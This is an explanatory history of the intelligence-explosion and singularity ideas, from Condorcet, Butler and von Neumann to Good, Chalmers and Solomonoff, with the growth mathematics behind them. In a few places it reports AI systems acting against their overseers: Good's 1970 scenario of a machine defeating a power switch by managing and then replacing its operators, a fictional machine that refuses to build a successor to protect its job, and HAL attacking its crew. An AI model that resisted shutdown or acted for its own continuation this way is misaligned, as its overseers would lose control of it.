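# A history of the intelligence explosion and the technological singularity

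## What do "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems repeatedly design more capable successors. The technological singularity is a looser term. Some writers use it to mean an intelligence explosion, others a point in the future beyond which nobody can foresee events, and others the acceleration of technological change in general. The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" for it in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in a 2005 book.

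The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning behind the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines, it can design a machine better than itself, because people designed the first machine. The new machine can then do the same. If every machine in the line does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines, ending in superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level in nearly every domain.

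None of this requires technical change in general to be speeding up, or the future to be unforeseeable. Those are separate claims, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, sorted claims about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He wrote the essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research organisation he co-founded. For each school he gave a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

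The core claim of accelerating change is that people's intuitions about the future are linear, so they expect about as much change ahead as they have already lived through. But technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who judge by the recent past will therefore underestimate future change. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate of this school.

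In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. The core claim of the event horizon view is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. Vinge used "singularity" in this sense, which Yudkowsky says is the original one. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". The chess example doesn't fully support the strong claim, though, because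 a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win.

The idea of an intelligence explosion starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The core claim is that people or machines with improved minds would use them to make the next improvement. The strong claim is that this loop would behave like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and pass far beyond the human level before physical limits stopped it.

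Whether an explosion occurs depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more or fewer than one other. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement yields a total of ten improvements, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the total grows without limit. A machine could therefore improve itself many times without an explosion, and many later disputes are about whether this average is above or below one.

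The core claims of the three schools support one another, since technology that accelerates its own development could well lead to improved minds, and improved minds would make for a strange future. But the strong versions conflict when, for example, someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon view rules out any such forecast, because it would require predicting what a smarter mind would do. The strong explosion view allows forecasts, but this one would be wrong because progress would depart from the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the work. The event-horizon and explosion views are also hard to reconcile with each other, because saying that machine intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits is itself a prediction about what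 happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

A person can therefore hold all three core claims at once. But anyone who uses a smooth curve to predict a date, and then says that nothing can be known about what follows, needs to explain why the curve holds until that date and then stops holding.

### How many senses are there?

Other authors have counted more than three. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

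- accelerating change
- technology that speeds the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to some new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular life
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity and interconnection
- an inflexion point, at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
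- infinite progress in a finite time

The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by "singularity", since change slows down after it. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition with no argument attached. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He concludes that the nine definitions fall into three main groups, which are essentially the same as Yudkowsky's.

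Sandberg points out that many attempts to predict the date of the singularity rest on historical series, such as population, economic output or lists of great inventions. Such data bear on accelerating change, which is supposed to be under way already. They can hardly confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, which would begin only when machines of a certain ability exist. Evidence that innovation has slowed since 1970, for example, would count against Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change but would matter much less to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

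Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. In a loose sense, it is any ever-faster technical change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense, in his view, falls between these and refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) emphasizes the outcome, a "fundamental discontinuity in human history" after which humanity's fate depends largely on its dealings with artificial agents.

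### Terms for the process

Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a superintelligence in his sense need not be conscious. He has to assume that intelligence can be compared between very different systems, and he grants that a critic might reject this assumption.

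Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the methods and tools used to make AI systems, including itself. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. The word "self" can mislead, because the process may involve far more than a program rewriting its own code. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI improves chip technology, and AI expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. An explosion might require only the software loop, both the software and chip technology loops, or all three.

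Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, and proposed durations range from days to decades or more. Separately, takeoff could be local, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, or distributed, with many projects advancing together through trade and copying. In principle, takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, since human engineers might make all the improvements themselves.

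Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to reproduce the person's behaviour and problem-solving. Writers also call the result an upload or an "em". The idea appears in this literature for two reasons. First, it could lead to human-level AI without a theory of intelligence, given a good enough copy of a working brain. Second, software is easy to duplicate, so once one emulated engineer exists, the supply and price of hardware limit how many there can be.

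### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How fast any of this would go depends on the law of growth, and two laws recur throughout the literature. Let x be the quantity that grows, such as a population, the output of an economy or some measure of machine ability. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx

where dx/dt is the amount added per unit of time and k is a constant. If one divides both sides by x, the growth rate comes out as k whatever the size of x. Money at a fixed rate of interest behaves this way. The time to double never changes, and x is finite at every date, however distant.

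Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

where e is some number above zero (and has nothing to do with the constant 2.718 that mathematicians also write as e). Now the growth rate is kx^e, which rises as x rises. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of world economic output over 12,000 years, explains where such an equation might come from. If two separate populations each grow exponentially at 2% a year, their total also grows at 2%, so the members need have no effect on one another. In hyperbolic growth they do have an effect. People copy each other's inventions, for instance, and a larger population has more inventions to copy. With e = 1, merging two equal populations doubles the growth rate.

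The solution takes two steps, which Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set as an exercise for students. Put everything containing x on one side, which gives x^−(1+e) dx = k dt, and integrate from a starting value x0. The result is

x = (x0^−e − ekt)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e k x0^e), where x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

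If x0 = 1, k = 0.1 a year and e = 1, both curves start at the same size and with the same growth rate of 10% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The exponential takes almost seven years for every doubling. After one year the two are equal to two decimal places, and even at year 5 they might be hard to tell apart in noisy data. The curve reaches infinity much later if e is smaller, in year 100 for e = 0.1 with everything else unchanged.

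Chalmers uses the same arithmetic to describe a "speed explosion". If AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion because machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

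Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Sandberg compares two cases, both starting from x = 1. If dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²), x becomes infinite at about t = 1.57. I doubt real measurements could distinguish such similar equations, which is a reason to care more about whether growth accelerates steeply than about whether the formula contains an infinity.

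No population, economy or machine can become infinite, so an infinity in the solution is a sign that the equation no longer describes its subject. Some factor that the equation leaves out must take over before the predicted date. Sandberg compares this to the theory of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities, which physicists read as marking the limits of the theory. The standard example in this field is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The missing factor turned out to be family size. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

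Some economists go further and rule out any growth equation that leads to an infinity. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, since a model can describe present and near-future growth well and fail only later. He is right, but such a model is less useful for forecasting than it may seem, because the formula doesn't show how long before its infinite date it will fail. The population curve failed 58 years early. Roodman's own projection has world output exploding around 2047, but he treats it as at most a sign of direction. He thinks output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the system may collapse as growth undermines something it depends on.

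## Who imagined accelerating progress and self-building machines before 1965?

The literature on the singularity combines two ideas that were already old when Good wrote in 1965. Some authors held that human progress speeds itself up, and a few of them calculated where the acceleration would end. Others imagined machines that make machines. Later writers have found the intelligence explosion in several of these texts, sometimes by adding steps that the originals lack.

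### Accelerating history

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the Terror, and died in prison in 1794. He divided history into ten epochs, the last of which was the future, and argued that progress leads to more progress, because better science improves teaching, which in turn improves science. He pointed out that an ordinary school-leaver of the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He expected the average lifespan to lengthen forever and thought that education might improve people's bodies and minds.

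Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, based on the jury theorem he published in 1785. Suppose that n people vote on whether a statement is true, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Prasad calls this approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity". On his reading, better group judgement leads to better schooling, which raises p, and to better medicine, which raises n, and both improve group judgement again.

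But the theorem doesn't describe an explosion, because the quantity that grows is a probability, which can't exceed 1, and the gains shrink as the group gets larger. The formula also doesn't include time, so it can't describe accelerating progress. The virtuous circle is part of Condorcet's social thought, but Prasad cites no equation by Condorcet for it. Condorcet left the proofs for the *Sketch* to a larger work that he didn't live to write.

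Prasad's claim also depends on defining the hypothesis broadly, as roughly the idea that accelerating knowledge and technology radically change humanity. Prasad's *Back to the Future* adds the necessary condition that a large number of beliefs become much more likely to be true within a short time. Condorcet fits the first part of this definition well, which makes him an early theorist of accelerating change. But he doesn't describe a designer that builds a better designer, which Good's idea requires.

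The American historian Henry Adams tried to formulate a law of accelerating progress that could predict dates. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured progress by the power people obtained from coal, which he reckoned had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Five years later, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he borrowed the idea of phase changes, such as ice melting or water boiling, from physical chemistry. He proposed that human thought also passes through phases, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated a mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, thought would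 reach that limit in about 2025.

These dates depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is 17 years if one counts in years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The rule also has no built-in end. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1 but never fall below it, so phases of a little over a year would continue forever. Adams stopped after the third. He described acceleration and computed an end point, but he relied on an analogy with physics instead of a mechanism, and his thinkers were all human.

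The population hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published in the journal *Science* in 1960 did have a mechanism behind it. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. People communicate, and can therefore act together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster per head. They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. This gave

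N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The typical error over the two millennia was 7%. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, and the authors called this date "doomsday". Since technology had always kept up with numbers, they wrote, their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

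The choice of Friday the 13th was a joke, since von Foerster and his coauthors gave the date an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* nevertheless introduced von Foerster as the latest man to foretell human extinction, and contrasted his "earnest and scholarly equations" with the visions of a mystic.

The formula did well for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that in 1994, about halfway from publication to doomsday, the population was still ahead of schedule. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break at around 2000, but growth had begun to slow earlier. At its peak in 1968, the growth rate was above the 1.7% that the formula required, so the population gained a lead over the curve. The required rate then kept rising, to 3.7% by 2000, while the real one fell. The lead hid the mechanism's failure for about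 two decades from anyone who compared only the totals. The formula gives 96 billion people for the start of 2025, about twelve times the real number. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for some means of holding families to just over two children, but families shrank without any worldwide control of the kind they proposed.

The 1960 paper has the feedback and the mathematical singularity that Condorcet and Adams lacked. But its equation models the growth of the human population and includes neither machines nor any increase in intelligence.

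### Machines that make machines

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, applied Darwin's new theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* signed "Cellarius". He observed that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals or plants had evolved. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed and repair them. He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

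Much of this is satire, but it contains a good part of the later argument: machines overtake people much faster than evolution works, and people can't easily stop because they depend on the machines. Butler also says that machinery already helps in "begetting machinery". He leaves out design by machines, since people think of every improvement in his letter. He says that the machines' reproduction will remain in human hands, although a few lines later he allows that they might develop reproductive organs of their own.

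Butler went further in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin's history of the idea of evolving machines, describes how he answered the objection that no machine gives birth to another of its kind. He compared a complicated machine to a city or a society, whose members reproduce collectively, and asked how many machines had not been made by other machines. He also described an economic feedback loop: manufacturers profit from machines that are good at making machines, so they spend money and thought on improving them. He saw "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements", though every cycle of this loop still depends on human buyers and engineers.

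In a talk to his Cambridge debating society in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a machine that learns by tightening the bands between wheels that turn together. He speculated that such a machine might, without engineers, make others like itself with slight accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest. The machines would improve through chance and selection, not by working out better designs. The talk was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone outside the society.

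Stories in science-fiction magazines began to describe machines that design other machines. Taylor and Dorin point to S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), in which machines learn to design their own offspring and replace humanity. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a superintelligent machine to fight them, which leads to a series of even more sophisticated machines, and the last of these defeats the invaders after the human race has died out. One of the last two humans consoles himself that machine evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and instruct it to make better versions of itself.

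Of these writers, Campbell comes closest to the intelligence explosion. He describes a superhuman designer, a succession of better designers and rapid progress, but gives no reason to believe this would happen. In a story, each new machine can succeed because the author wants it to, so Campbell didn't need to explain why improvements would keep coming, or come quickly, when each one makes the next design problem harder.

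The mathematician Alan Turing argued that superhuman machines were a real possibility. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The machine would record everything it had said, heard and done, along with indexes for finding similar situations in its past. To make a choice, it would look up what it had done before and how well that had turned out. A schoolmaster would guide it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. When past cases conflicted, the machine would at first follow a crude rule, such as counting the cases on each side. Late in its education, it would probably study how to resolve such conflicts for itself and find a more sophisticated rule.

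That last step is a modest form of self-improvement, since the machine changes how it makes decisions. But Turing thought it mattered little, because the crude rules would probably work well enough. At the end of the talk, he predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

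The machines in Turing's passage learn from a teacher, from experience and from conversation. They never build or design another machine, and Turing gives no reason why their progress should accelerate. Readers who already know Good's work can still easily read an intelligence explosion into the passage.

### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped plan the early electronic computers, asked what it would take for one machine to build another as complex as itself. His 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata* began with a conflict between two plausible beliefs. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to carry it out, so A ought to be more complex than B. On this reasoning, complexity falls with every generation. Yet living things produce offspring as complex as themselves,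 and over long periods evolution has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones.

To resolve the conflict he imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Three devices work there:

- A reads an instruction, which is a chain of parts that describes some machine, and builds the machine.
- B copies any instruction without carrying it out.
- C controls the other two. It has A build the machine and B copy the instruction, then places the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

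The three devices together form a machine, D. When D is given an instruction that describes D, A builds a second D, B copies the instruction, and C inserts the copy into the new D, so the result is an exact duplicate of the original. The instruction doesn't have to describe itself, because B can copy it directly. Otherwise it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

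The scheme also allows variation. If the instruction describes D and another machine F, the system reproduces itself and makes F as well. An accidental change in the part about F produces offspring that still reproduce but make something different. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and this kind of change to a mutation that doesn't kill the organism.

John von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Lecturing at the University of Illinois in 1949, he guessed that this threshold was in the millions of elementary parts. He said that above it, machines building machines could, "if properly arranged", become "explosive", with each machine making others more complex and capable than itself.

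Although von Neumann used the word "explosive", he did not make the argument that Good made sixteen years later. His construction establishes only that a machine can reproduce itself in principle. The threshold was a conjecture, and he admitted that it would remain vague until somebody had defined complexity properly. More importantly, he explained that A can build something larger and more intricate than itself because it receives a longer instruction, which already contains the product's complexity. Nothing in A, B or C can write a better instruction. Evolution produces better instructions by chance and selection over many generations, and in a factory an engineer writes them. For an intelligence explosion, a machine would have to write the instruction for a machine better than itself. Von Neumann showed that building the better machine need not be an obstacle, but he left open whether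 a machine could design it.

### The "essential singularity"

Von Neumann died in February 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalls a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam writes that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

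This sentence is the only evidence that von Neumann used the term. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and doesn't quote von Neumann directly, so the wording may be Ulam's. Ulam sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 and described it as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes. Prasad makes the remark sound firmer than it is when he says that von Neumann "was quoted as claiming" that progress was approaching a mathematical singularity.

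Near an essential singularity in mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value again and again, without settling on one or tending to infinity. A hyperbola, by contrast, does tend to infinity at its singularity. Taken literally, the phrase therefore suits a future that nobody can predict better than it suits infinite growth. However, one paraphrased sentence isn't enough to show that either man had the technical meaning in mind.

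Ulam's sentence about the singularity mentions acceleration and a break in history, but not machines. It follows a passage about von Neumann's fear that future generations might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam discusses automata three pages later, as a new branch of mathematics that illness prevented von Neumann from finishing, and does not connect them to the singularity there.

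## What did I. J. Good argue in 1965, and how was it received?

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later helped develop the codebreaking computer Colossus. In 1959 he wrote a report for IBM on the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units modelled on nerve cells. The report already contained the idea of an explosion. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a passage in which Good wrote that a sufficiently capable machine could be put to work designing a better one.

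Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. This long essay grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963.

### The argument

The argument for the explosion takes up three sentences of about fifty pages. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
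2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

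Step 3 is open to doubt because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while whole industries design computers. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still achieve less than all of them together. Step 4 is also partly true by definition, since the first ultraintelligent machine would already far surpass human intelligence. The step adds the claim that improvement would continue explosively, but Good offers no separate argument for this.

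Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical. He thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the money, but gave no basis for that figure.

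Quotations often omit the proviso about docility, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good expected the machine to explain how people could control it and didn't claim to know how himself, so people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had any independent way of controlling it.

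### What quotation usually leaves out

The essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good offers little defence of this claim. He says that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems they create as well as those caused by "microbes and men". But he also mentions that people might become redundant. He starts from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggests that the machine would be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain".

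Most of the essay is about the brain. Good thought engineers would need to understand human thought better before they could build the machine, so he developed a "subassembly theory" from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of nerve cells that excite one another and stay active together for about half a second. Good added that a tired assembly breaks up into smaller, more tightly connected groups, the subassemblies, which typically stay active for about ten seconds. Different assemblies share subassemblies, so the ones still active help determine which assembly fires next and thus serve as a short-term memory.

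One of Good's examples is a man reciting pi from memory. He can't work out the next digit from the last one alone, because each digit has many different successors. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, any six in a row determine the seventh. For example, 5 follows 415926. In Good's theory, the last six digits have all left behind subassemblies, which have faded to different degrees, and together these are enough to trigger the right digit.

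Good concluded that the machine should store meanings instead of wordings, because that would take far fewer entries and links between them. If every proposition could be put in 100 ways, storing each wording separately would take 100 times as many entries and 10,000 times as many links between pairs. He expected the first machine to use a vast artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. People would teach it as they teach a child, partly by reward and punishment. He also thought money and size could make up for a lack of ingenuity, so a carelessly designed machine with ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one with a billion.

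But the theory concerns only the first ultraintelligent machine. Good declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them. He therefore wrote at length about how to build the first one, but very little about why an intelligence explosion would follow.

In the conclusions of his 1965 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In a short 1962 piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had guessed 1978. There he described an explosion in science, and in a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a business can grow too large. He thought the odds were against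 a ceiling, but if there was one, he placed his hopes for explosive progress in specially bred human geniuses. He left out the discussion of a ceiling when he made the argument in 1965.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is superintelligence.

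1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which means unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Soon after" means within decades, and "before long" means within centuries.

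Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second premise, which replaces Good's remark about doubling the cost, depends on people creating AI by an "extendible method", one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming is probably such a method, since people can usually improve a program. Ordinary reproduction is not, because parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it.

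The explosion depends on the third premise, and Good's wording is too weak to guarantee one, because a machine that designs a better machine may design one that is only slightly better. For this premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The table shows why the thesis matters. In every case, the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, and its successor is 10% more intelligent.

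| Gains in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.56 | no limit, but about 620 generations to reach 2 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | never exceeds 1.22 |

In all three rows, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could. Only the first row looks like an explosion, and then only if the generations follow one another quickly.

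Chalmers thinks the most promising way to resist the argument is to deny the proportionality thesis. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish as in the last row of the table, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He replies that physics presumably sets some limit, but there is little reason to expect it near the human level. As for diminishing returns, he expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He notes that Turing helped to bring about the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance, even though the difference in ability between them is fairly small. Even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

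The Turing example is weaker evidence than Chalmers needs. It suggests that a little extra ability can make a great difference when a field is ready for a discovery. But the thesis is about a long series of designers, each of whom starts where the last one stopped and may face a harder problem, and one person's success at one moment is little evidence of how the difficulty rises along that series.

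The debate that followed did little to settle this. Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in 2012 and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard him present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the published paper does define them. Prinz (2013) called the reasoning problematic, but thought the most serious problem was that human life might end before a singularity could happen. That would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so his conclusion already allows for it.

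### Reception before 1990

Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and this changed little in the next two decades. Muehlhauser discusses seven works from 1966 to 1988 in his timeline, which he calls incomplete. Two are novels and two are by Good. In another, a 1974 article, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening claim almost word for word but added that the machine might instead make humanity redundant.

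In a 1970 article, Good returned to the question of control. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. He answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and later replace them with robots, so people would have to consider its motives. He proposed an association to study the implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Nothing seems to have come of the proposal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) may have been the first to cite the article for what it says about superintelligence.

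Good reached far more people through the cinema. The director Stanley Kubrick consulted him about supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on the crew of a spaceship. HAL fails Good's proviso that the machine be docile, but it never designs a better machine. Audiences could learn to fear an intelligent computer without encountering the idea of an intelligence explosion.

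### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, described the feedback with equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which doesn't mention Good. He distinguished a machine with roughly one person's ability from a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, which avoided the problem with Good's comparison to a single person. He also noted that self-improvement had so far failed in practice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon couldn't get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat couldn't get his program Eurisko to find good rules of thumb for itself.

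In Solomonoff's model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows by the amount spent times what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he thought it was then doing.

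Dividing the second equation by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, and integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. If one puts this back into the first equation, the result is

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculates that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the artificial researchers do most of the later work to make computing cheaper.

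To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then give R = 0.1 and put the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. This estimate covers only the hardware, and Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected between 1 and 50 years after 1985.

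He didn't expect the infinity to actually occur. The critical assumption, he wrote, was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But that estimate relies on the steepest part of the same equation's curve, where c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity.

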